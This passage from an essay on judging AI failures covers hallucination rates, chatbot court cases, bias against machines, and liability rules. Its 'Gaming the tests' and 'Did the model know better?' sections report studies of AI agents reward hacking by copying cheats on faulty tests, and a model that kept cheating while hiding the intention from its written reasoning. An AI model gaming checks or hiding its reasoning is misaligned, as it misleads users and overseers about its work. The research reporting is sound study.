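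The same samples help to sort individual mistakes. Suppose the right answer comes up 72% of the time on the 80 questions where it wins the vote, 16% of the time on another 15, and never on the last five, for an average of 60%. A user who asks each question once should expect 40 wrong answers: about 22 on questions where a vote would have given the right answer, about 13 on questions where the right answer sometimes comes up but loses the vote, and five on questions the chatbot never gets right. So a little over half of its mistakes are failures by the capability standard, provided that using 20 times the computing is a reasonable precaution. It may well be for a tax return with thousands of pounds at stake, but not for a recipe.

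For misconduct, a model's worst attempts matter more than its best. An agent that cheats on 7% of tasks has about a 77% chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks, if the tasks are independent. An honest attempt among the 20 shows that the agent could have behaved, but the user is affected by every attempt.

### Guessing

*AA-Omniscience*, a leaderboard from the research firm Artificial Analysis, tests how often models guess when they don't know a fact. A model's "hallucination rate" is how often it gives a wrong answer when it can't give the correct one. In fall 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the leaderboard.

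The human baseline for guessing depends heavily on which people are chosen. A pub quiz team guesses nearly every time it doesn't know an answer, while a reference librarian would rather say that she doesn't know. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine presumably want it to act like the librarian.

By the capability standard, Argon's 4% shows that a leading model can usually recognise when to decline. It doesn't show that Astra should match that rate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. As with the radiology clinic's threshold, judging the trade-off also requires the number of right answers. For two other models, this number can be worked out from the hallucination rate and Artificial Analysis's main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The firm gives Gemini 4 Carbon an index of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 one of 48, and in October it put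 their hallucination rates at 11% and 50%.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Opus gets about seven more questions right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. That might be a good trade-off for someone who checks every answer, but it would be a bad one for a patient asking about doses. Part of the difference may come from the models' knowledge, not only from how readily they guess.

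The best available performance has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right only slightly more often than wrong. A developer could then have excused a low score by saying that nobody did much better, but in less than a year that was no longer true.

An investigator can test whether Astra could have avoided a particular guess by asking it the same question several times. If it gives five different birth years for the same person, it was guessing, and software that compared the answers would have detected this. Farquhar and colleagues built a detector on roughly this principle in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method misses errors that a model repeats every time, because it can't distinguish them from knowledge. A guess that varies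 between attempts is therefore a clearer failure by the capability standard than a consistent mistake.

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which need careful reading. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for an earlier Astra model gave its rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 pm. The rate given for the model before that also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. These rates cannot be compared with the 59%, which comes from a different test and covers only the questions the model failed to get right.

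### Gaming the tests

Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied it in more than 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

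Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

People copy bad examples too. Vaid cites Dutch field experiments by Keizer and colleagues (2008), who left an envelope containing a visible five-euro note sticking out of a mailbox. When the mailbox was clean, 13% of passers-by stole the envelope, and when it was covered in graffiti, 27% did. This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid found, but graffiti is a much weaker hint than a colleague's cheat marked "accepted". Vaid did not test people, and a fair human baseline would require giving programmers the same faulty test, rule, record and reward for passing.

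The capability standard is easier to apply because Vaid changed one thing at a time. The agents could follow the rule, since nearly all did when they worked alone. Much of the cheating depended on the wording around the task. Among lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated when one added sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. So some of the responsibility lies with whoever writes the instructions, who may not be the model's developer.

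The conversation history also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents whose conversation included an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose conversation included no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation between tasks is an easy precaution, though it discards any useful context the first agent built up.

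Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, did better still, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result from a rival's model is strong evidence that honest behaviour was feasible on the task. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally more honest, and Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

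### Did the model know better?

A pupil who copies because she thinks the exercise is collaborative is less to blame than one who knows that it isn't. Some evidence suggests that models are more like the second pupil. After OpenAI's o3 model gamed a task, the testing organisation METR asked it whether it had kept to the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) read the reasoning that a model wrote during training and found explicit plans to get round the tests.

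A model's answer after it acts doesn't prove that it had the same thought when it acted. Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, but it can leave out what caused the act.

Vaid's agents may also have had a partial excuse. In their written reasoning they often cited the teammate's accepted cheat, much as a new employee might conclude that a rule nobody enforces no longer applies. To test this, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore explains part of the behaviour. Most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, perhaps because it showed them the only code that passed.

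How a developer should be judged depends partly on whether its model knew better, even if a model cannot deserve blame. Preventing a kind of cheat that no model can recognise may require research that nobody has done. But if the model recognises the cheat when asked, the developer could have had a second copy inspect the work before anyone relied on it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Using such a reviewer would have required little more than another reading of the code.

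A reviewer has to do more than label cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. Removing rejected work from the record would probably help, as would a warning. In another experiment, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

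A model that can tell cheating from honest work is more dangerous in one respect, because it can hide its cheating. When Baker and colleagues trained a model heavily with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. A model that can't tell the difference would still be a worse choice. It wouldn't try to hide its cheating, but it would be useless as a reviewer, and its developer could plead ignorance, much as a carmaker can blame a failure on a missing sensor.

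### The standards developers set

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Such a professional does careful work even if nobody will check it, and is honest about mistakes. This standard is similar to that of the careful and competent driver, but applied to office work.

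The constitution then tells Claude to adjust for how its circumstances and abilities differ from a person's, which moves the test closer to the capability standard. A lawyer with an hour to review a 300-page contract might be forgiven for skimming the appendices, but a model that can read it all in a minute has no such excuse. The adjustment can also make the model more cautious, because a professional can call a client to check who is asking and a chatbot usually can't.

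Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than it would ask most people to be. Many people think it is kind to say they love a disappointing present, but Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies. A developer that rejects the ordinary human standard for its model can hardly answer a complaint about the model's flattery by saying that people flatter too.

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses guessing more directly by ranking the possible outcomes, which requires no comparison with a human. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, each of Astra's wrong guesses was worse than declining to answer, though the ranking doesn't settle how many right answers the company should give up to avoid wrong ones.

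These documents describe aims, and a model can fall short of an aim even if no one was careless. But they make it hard to call some failures unforeseeable. In its document, Anthropic tells Claude not to write code that merely forces tests to pass, so the company clearly knew a model might do this.

### Chatbots in court

Courts have so far focused more on the company than on the chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to Air Canada's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether the company had taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate (Rivers, 2024). The tribunal found that it hadn't, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including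 interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He thought it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. He didn't ask how often human agents misstate the fare rules, or what better software could have done. The airline would probably have lost under either standard, because the correct policy was on a page that the chatbot linked to. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance for a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and still gets an answer wrong.

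A Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on several grounds, including negligence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher in the same position, with the skill and experience typical of the profession.

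The court ended up comparing OpenAI with other AI companies, though this standard sounds like a demanding human baseline, since a careful newspaper editor wouldn't print an accusation of embezzlement without checking it. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that its efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, says OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it. The judge in the tugboat case had warned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

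Walters' lawyer also argued that a prudent man wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people, as the ABA Journal reports. The judge, Tracie Cason, replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. She was right, because otherwise any error would make a developer liable, whatever care it took. But a claimant today could offer the kind of evidence Walters lacked. If one leading model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly and another on 59%, the second company's expert will find it harder to say that the company could have done nothing more.

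Another such case may get further. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a court refused in July to dismiss a claim against Google over its AI's false statements.

The suits over deaths raise the choice of comparator more sharply but have done little to resolve it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her son Sewell Setzer killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, which allowed arguments about safer feasible designs. Garcia also accused the company of failing to take ordinary and reasonable care with minor customers. A jury might therefore have applied both standards,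 but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), so anyone with a remaining claim may have to compete with its other creditors.

The rulings against OpenAI have mostly been procedural. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge grouped together at least nine suits. In a related federal case, another judge refused to wait for the state courts. Courthouse News lists the claims in that case as including both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and warnings, so both standards are still available there too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state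 attorneys general in a single day in October.

OpenAI's defence in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how much the choice of comparator matters. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court agrees, the claimants will lose the design-defect tests, which are the easiest way to apply the capability standard. In an earlier motion, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned.

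That may be true of OpenAI's employees, who can't read every conversation. But software can scan far more conversations than any staff could. Under the capability standard, the court would therefore need to know what the gunman typed, whether a model shown the same messages would have recognised the danger, and how many harmless users it would also have flagged.

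## Checking the judgment for bias

Anyone judging how a chatbot handled a gunman's messages, or how fast a self-driving car was going outside a school, already knows the outcome and that a machine was involved. In experiments, each of these facts changes how people judge identical conduct. People can therefore choose a sensible standard and still misapply it.

### The same accident with two drivers

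In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) ran two experiments on 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges in the United States. In the first, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a woman who was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. A flash of light off a mirrored building had made the road look clear, to a human driver in one version and to a driverless taxi's sensors in the other. In both versions, the judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

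On average, the judges gave the driverless taxi 52% of the fault and the human driver 43%. That gap can decide whether a pedestrian is compensated at all, because the judges sat in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, where a pedestrian who is more than half to blame gets nothing. Sixty-seven percent of judges gave the driverless taxi at least half the fault, while 51% gave the human driver that much. So about one pedestrian in six would be compensated only because a computer was driving.

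In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 other judges had to decide how much it owed a man for his pain and suffering. The mean award was $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a person was driving, but the median was $100,000 in both cases. The means differed because of the very low and very high awards. Twenty-one judges awarded nothing when a person was driving, compared with nine when the taxi was driverless, and a few more judges awarded at least $1 million in the driverless case than in the human one. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure.

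The gap in damages is hard to defend, because the man had the same stiff neck and headaches in both versions and the same company was paying. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined a harder impact, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or may have wanted to punish the company. Neither is a good reason when the court already knows the injuries and only has to compensate for them.

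There are better arguments for the gap in fault, although Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute it to bias and Woods would presumably call it robophobia. Similar accident rates don't imply similar abilities, since a car could react much faster than people, read a street much worse, and have the same accident rate. A judge might also think that engineers had years to prepare for glare, perhaps by fitting radar, which glare doesn't affect, while the human driver had only an instant. That is the capability standard, but the judges lacked the facts to apply it because the case didn't specify which sensors the taxi had.

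But at least some of these judges were open to bias. In Minnesota and Texas, the human driver was named Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie. Brad got at least half the fault from 43% of judges, DeShawn from 49% and Bonnie from 60%. The gap between Brad and Bonnie is probably not chance, and no difference in equipment can explain it.

### Blame and beliefs about ability

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) found that people do not blame machines more than humans in every kind of accident, as judges and jurors would if they simply disliked machines. The researchers, at Cardiff University, showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents. Half read that an advanced autonomous system was driving, and half that an experienced person was. Both drivers were described as having an "impeccable safety record".

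Participants blamed the machine more than the human in every incident but one of the six, in which pedestrians walked into the road from around a stopped bus. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the bus made the difference, because passengers who have just got off often cross the road and people expect a human driver to think of that.

They tested this idea on 200 new participants, using two versions of each of four incidents. In one version of the first incident, a pedestrian stands at the kerb facing the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. Participants tended to blame the human more when there was a clear warning and the machine more when there was little warning. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

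The pattern suggests that people already apply a kind of capability standard. They blamed each driver more for failing at what they thought it was good at, which was reacting quickly for the machine and seeing trouble coming for the human. If they had held both drivers to a single human baseline, they would have blamed them equally for the same conduct. In the first experiment, participants who already distrusted automated cars blamed them no more than other participants did, which is hard to explain if the blame came from prejudice.

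But they based this standard on beliefs about what machines can do, and those beliefs may be wrong or out of date. The error can also favour the company. A line of parents' cars outside a school is the kind of warning that people expect a human to understand and a machine to miss. A jury might therefore be lenient with Waymo on the question Koopman thinks matters most, which is why the car hadn't already slowed down. If the car's software is good at anticipating danger, Waymo would benefit from the public's low opinion of that software.

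The seriousness of the accident matters too, but the evidence is mixed on how. Joo, Lee-Won and Kim (2026), in *Not All Mistakes Are Judged Alike*, asked 800 people about driving errors. Participants judged humans and algorithms about equally harshly for fatal errors, but forgave humans more readily for minor ones. In the first Cardiff experiment, by contrast, the machine attracted extra blame only after a collision, not after a near miss. Perhaps people have so little tolerance for any driver after a death that no difference can show.

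### When a human shares the blame

When a person and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the person more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies of cars with a main driver and a backup that could intervene. If only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. In other cases, the main driver failed to swerve round a pedestrian, the backup failed to correct the mistake, and the pedestrian died. For these cases, participants in the first study rated the human's blame and causal responsibility about 17 points higher than the machine's on a 100-point scale.

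The machine also got less blame for the same failure when a human was there to share the blame. In the second study, its blame score was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when it had a human backup. Some leniency is reasonable, since a carmaker may expect the backup to catch some of the car's mistakes. But carmakers should know how badly people can do that job, as the Tempe crash showed.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too easy on carmakers in crashes like these. There is good evidence for the direction of their result, but not for its size. When participants read realistic newspaper articles, the gap was 11 points in one study and less than 3 in another, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Real juries can also be severe on a carmaker when the driver shares the fault, as in the Benavides case against Tesla.

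In *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* ("Attributing responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles"), participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. They expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving than taxi passengers.

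Blaming an AI system can hurt the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI system, which nobody can sue. When the researchers told these jurors to leave it out and divide the fault again, they moved some of its share to the victim or to the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure.

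Suppose a juror gives the victim 35% of the fault, the company 25%, the user 10% and the AI 30%. If the juror spreads the AI's share over the others in proportion to their own shares, the victim's share rises to 50%. Some states bar any recovery at 50%, so a victim there who lost $100,000 would get nothing. If the company took on the AI's whole share instead, the victim could recover $65,000.

### Knowing the ending

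Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. A related error, outcome bias, is to judge a decision by its result even when luck determined the result.

Outcomes had a large effect in three newer experiments from Cardiff, described in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, a car crosses the centre line to get round something, such as a stopped tow truck or a pedestrian in the road. An event the driver couldn't have foreseen, such as another car reversing out of a driveway, then leads to either a collision or a near miss.

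| Average blame, out of 10 | Collision | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the line was legal | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Crossing the line was illegal | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Whether the driver was a human or a machine mattered much less. When crossing was illegal, the machine averaged 4.5 and the human 3.9. When it was legal, participants blamed the machine more only in emergencies. The comparison of outcomes is flawed because the collision stories also told participants that staying in the lane would have turned out better, while the near-miss stories told them it would have turned out worse. Some of the effect may come from that prompting, although a claimant's lawyer would make the same kind of suggestion in court.

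In the third experiment, the car obeyed the law and stayed behind the line, and participants again blamed the machine more than the human. They therefore gave machines extra blame both for crossing the line illegally and for staying behind it. This looks more like bias than a settled view of what the car should have done, though it doesn't prove that the participants were inconsistent, because different people took part in each experiment and the outcomes weren't quite the same.

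Hindsight can badly distort Learned Hand's test for negligence. In the earlier example of a car passing a school queue, the chance of an avoidable collision was one in ten million and the expected harm was one cent. A juror who has just heard about an injured child may feel that the chance was closer to one in a thousand, which raises the expected harm to $100. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that would justify a delay of up to five hours at every queue. No juror would ask for a delay that long, but any precaution that costs less than $100 would seem worth taking.

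The capability standard is more prone to hindsight bias than the human baseline. After a car hits a child, its logs contain so many sensor readings that someone who knows where she was can usually find one that pointed to her. A human driver leaves no such record, and jurors who drive know how much they miss. But logs from ordinary journeys can help correct the bias. If the cars in a fleet had recorded the far-side door of a parked car opening 5,000 times, and a child had run out only once, the open door was a weak warning.

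### When a harsher verdict is fair

It is fair to judge a machine more harshly if there is evidence that it had, or should have had, an ability that would have prevented the harm. A human with the same ability should be judged the same way. If the human taxi driver had been wearing glasses that removed the glare, had seen the woman clearly and had driven into her anyway, any judge would give that driver more than 43% of the fault. A similar increase would be fair if the driverless taxi's radar had detected her. But if the flash had kept every sensor on the taxi from detecting her, and no feasible sensor or software would have done better, the extra nine points would be bias.

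Some blame is unjustified under both standards. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused the crash. People who had been driving blamed the other car, but people whose car drove itself blamed their own, even though it had done nothing that a careful human or a better machine would have avoided.

A legislature can also choose to be stricter with machines. When Germany legalised automated vehicles, it doubled the maximum liability for death or injury. Whether or not that was wise, companies can plan for a public rule, whereas they can't plan for, or easily appeal against, an extra $74,000 that a judge adds without saying why.

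A large South Korean experiment should help to separate bias from a higher standard. Cho and colleagues (2025) preregistered its design as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*. Each of the 6,200 participants judged six night-time collisions at junctions, dividing the fault between the two sides and setting an amount for pain and suffering. The defendant's car was either human-driven or autonomous. The autonomous cars either had or lacked a latest-generation infrared camera, and were either better than human drivers at predicting and avoiding accidents or only as good. The cases used legal language for 4,200 participants and everyday words such as "responsibility" for the other 2,000.

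If participants give extra blame even to an autonomous car that has no special camera and only matches human drivers, that is good evidence of bias. If they add blame only when the car has the camera or superior abilities, they are probably applying a capability standard. If the camera alone increases the blame, the omitted-sensor problem also applies to ordinary people's verdicts.

Cho and colleagues finished collecting data on 31 March 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. Their pilot study of 300 people found some bias against autonomous cars in the division of fault but none in the damages. The damages finding differs from the American judges' awards, but the pilot is too small to be conclusive.

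### Checks a judge can use

The best protection against hindsight bias is to write down, before learning the outcome, which human the system will be compared with and how much of the system's design is open to change. Regulators can do this before any crash happens, as the UN did when it put numerical driver models into its lane-keeping regulation. A judge can't, because there would be no lawsuit if nobody had been hurt, but a court could appoint an expert who doesn't know the outcome. The expert would watch recordings that stop a few seconds before the crash, mixed with recordings of uneventful journeys, and say how fast the car should be going in each. The Italian radiologists who reviewed old mammograms worked in much the same way.

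The next check is for the judge to rewrite the facts so that a person did exactly what the machine did, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge should be able to name the ability that explains the change and point to the evidence for it. When a human and a machine shared control of a car, the judge can replace the human backup with a second machine and ask whether the first machine's driving now looks worse. It is hard to do this honestly alone, because someone who has already reached one verdict will want the other to match. Lawyers preparing a case can avoid this problem by giving each version to a different group of mock jurors.

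The judge should also ask for specific error rates. The judges in the glare case knew that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates overall, and the gap appeared anyway. They would have learned more from knowing how many times in a thousand this taxi fails to detect a pedestrian in glare, how often attentive drivers fail, and how often a more cautious taxi would brake unnecessarily. Figures like these can correct a belief that computers are never fooled, or that they can't anticipate anything. The mock-juror studies of radiologists suggest that error rates change verdicts, though not always in the right direction.

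Rachlinski and Wistrich also recommend that judges explain in a written opinion why they are treating a machine differently. Writing the explanation may do little to correct the judge's own bias. In an earlier study with Chris Guthrie, they found that asking judges for an explanation didn't make them rely less on misleading intuitions. The reasons people give can also differ from their real ones. After learning the rule that decided whether the victim would be paid, a few of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors changed their division of fault in ways that affected the outcome. They justified the change with new arguments and didn't mention the rule or the money. A written opinion is still useful because an appeal court can check the stated reason against the evidence.

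## Choosing a rule that gives developers good incentives

Years before a court judges an AI failure, developers decide how much to spend on preventing it, partly by guessing which failures they will have to pay for. A legislature choosing between the human baseline and the capability standard therefore has to consider what each would lead companies to build, as well as whether the verdicts would be fair.

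### Three designs and four rules

Suppose a company can build its self-driving software in three ways. Design 1 costs nothing extra and causes $100 million of harm a year, the same as human drivers would cause over the same miles. Design 2 costs an extra $20 million a year and causes $40 million of harm. Design 3 costs an extra $45 million a year and causes $30 million of harm.

The total cost to society, spending plus harm, is 100 for design 1, 60 for design 2 and 75 for design 3, so design 2 is the best. Design 3 is safer, but it requires 25 more spending than design 2 and prevents only 10 more harm.

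The company instead adds the spending to the damages it expects to pay and picks the design with the lowest total.

| Rule | Company's cost, design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | It builds | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do no worse than a human | 0 | 20 | 45 | Design 1 | 100 |
| Do whatever is possible | 100 | 60 | 45 | Design 3 | 75 |
| Take cost-justified care | 100 | 20 | 45 | Design 2 | 60 |
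| Strict liability | 100 | 60 | 75 | Design 2 | 60 |

All three designs meet the human baseline, so under that rule the company never pays damages and has no reason to spend anything. If the law instead requires whatever is possible, only design 3 passes. Design 1 would then cost the company 100 in damages and design 2 would cost it 60 (20 spent plus 40 in damages), so design 3 is cheapest.

A duty to take cost-justified care applies the Hand formula one step at a time. Moving from design 1 to design 2 costs 20 and prevents 60 of harm, so the company must do it. Moving to design 3 costs another 25 and prevents only 10 more, so the company need not. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm whichever design it builds, so its total cost equals society's and it also chooses design 2. The victims bear the remaining 40 of harm under the duty of care, while the company bears it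 under strict liability.

The first rule can work if it uses a more demanding human comparator. If a careful and competent driver would cause only 60 of harm, design 1 fails and the company builds design 2. But if that driver would cause only 35, design 2 fails too and the company builds design 3. The human baseline leads to the right design only by luck, because how well people drive is unrelated to what it costs to improve software.

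The second rule may be less wasteful than it looks in the table, which assumes that a company in breach pays for all the harm its cars cause. If courts charged the company only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented, it would owe 10 for design 2, for a total of 30, and would build that design and pay the damages. But a court would then have to decide which crashes design 3 would have avoided, which brings back the dispute over cars that were never built.

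### What the example leaves out

Everyone in the example knows all the figures. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that courts could come close to knowing that much. They would have to decide, for instance, whether sensors should detect black ice or how much testing a new structural material needs.

Uncertainty about the verdict can change which design a company chooses. Suppose the duty is to take cost-justified care, but the company fears that a jury will condemn design 2 anyway. If it puts the chance of that above about 62%, design 2 costs it more than 45 on average, and design 3 becomes the better choice. Hindsight bias makes this kind of mistake fairly likely. Courts can also be too lenient. Kyle Logue points out in an article for the Cato Institute that they may rely too much on industry custom, which can lag behind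 cost-justified care. Strict liability avoids both errors because the court only has to measure the harm, although judges can get that wrong too.

The liability rule also affects how much people use the service. Under a duty of care, victims bear the remaining 40 of harm, so the fare doesn't include it. Passengers who valued the service at 50 would buy it at a fare that covered the 20 of safety spending, although it costs society 60. Under strict liability, the fare would have to cover the full 60, and they wouldn't buy it. Logue criticizes negligence rules for car makers on the same grounds, arguing that they lead to too many cars on the road even if courts apply them perfectly.

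Harm also depends on what other people do. If the company pays for everything, people around its cars have less financial reason to take care. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), in an early draft, finds that strict liability can still work well if courts reduce or refuse damages when the victim was careless. The problem is probably small for pedestrians, because the risk of injury already gives them a strong reason to be careful. It may be larger for drivers deciding how closely to follow one of these cars.

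Finally, companies worry about their reputations. If the crashes from design 1 drove away business worth more than 20, the company would build design 2 even under the human baseline. This pressure protects passengers best because they choose which car to get into, whereas a cyclist doesn't choose which cars pass her.

### Abbott's lenient rule for safer machines

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, thinks the law's main aim should be to get safer machines into use. Under his proposal, a maker first has to prove that its machine is safer on average than a person. If it succeeds, an injured person can recover damages from the maker only by showing that what the machine did would have been negligent in a human. Strict liability returns if the machine's record turns out to be much worse than promised. Abbott's example is a car that was expected to cause one death every 200 million miles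 but causes one every 50 million.

Abbott's best argument is that when a machine is already much safer than people, spreading it does more good than refining it. If two cars each travel 10 billion miles, a human driver who kills one person per 100 million miles will kill 100, and software that is ten times safer will kill 10, for a total of 110. Making the software ten times safer again would save nine lives and bring the total to 101. Putting the existing software in both cars would save 90 and bring it to 20. Abbott therefore accepts a weaker incentive to refine the software in exchange for wider use.

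The arithmetic is right, but it supports a lenient rule only if liability is what keeps humans driving. If the obstacle is the price, the weather or a missing permit, a lenient rule gives up some safety without replacing any human drivers. The loss could be considerable. According to Waymo's figures, an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica harder than its car did. Under Abbott's rule, a court that accepted this comparison would award her nothing, so the company would save nothing in damages by programming its cars to pass a school queue at 15 mph.

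Abbott also overstates how strict current American law is. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, observe that in most cases courts have softened strict liability with a test of reasonableness, so a maker that could not feasibly have done better already has a good defence. Abbott's proposal would mainly change the standard of comparison from a feasible machine to a reasonable person.

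In the second half of his plan, Abbott would judge people against machines once machines are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 mph. A driver who takes a second and a half to react needs about 155 feet to stop on a dry road, so he hits the child despite doing nothing wrong by today's standard. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, Abbott would hold the driver liable. He makes exceptions for people who had no such car available, couldn't afford one or had some other overriding reason to drive.

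The rule compares the driver with what an automated car would have done in the same event, which protects drivers in conditions where automated cars perform poorly. If automated cars are worse than people at driving on ice, a careful driver who skids on a frozen bridge owes nothing. A court would blame her if it asked only whether it was sensible to drive herself, given how safe automated cars are in general.

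### The cost of delay

About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars could do a tenth of the driving at half the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths.

Whether liability causes such a delay depends on how the law treats the alternative. Suppose design 2 would replace human drivers who cause 100 of harm. The drivers and their liability insurers pay 50 of that, and health insurers, taxpayers and the victims bear the rest. If running costs are otherwise equal, a taxi firm will choose design 2 or human drivers depending on which costs it less.

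| | Human drivers | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | 100 | 60 |
| Firm's bill if only the machine is strictly liable | 50 | 60 |
| Firm's bill if negligence applies to both | 50 | 20 |
| Firm's bill if strict liability applies to both | 100 | 60 |

With strict liability for the machine alone, the firm keeps its human drivers and society loses 40. Abbott's solution is the third row, while Logue prefers the last row. He would make manufacturers pay the economic losses from every crash involving their cars, including human-driven cars, without proof of negligence or a defect. Dangerous cars would then cost more to buy and safe ones less, so the rule would speed up the switch to safer machines. It would also preserve manufacturers' incentive to keep improving those machines, which Abbott's rule weakens.

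Logue's plan is better in theory, but it would raise the price of nearly every new car, and few legislators would want to defend that to voters. A subsidy could achieve the same result. If the government paid the firm a little over 10 to switch, the machine would be cheaper even under strict liability, victims would still be compensated, and society would be 40 better off. Abbott discusses vouchers of this kind, modelled on a US scheme that gave people $3,500 to $4,500 for trading in old cars. He prefers to relax liability, partly because that needs no public money, but it puts a cost on the people who get hurt.

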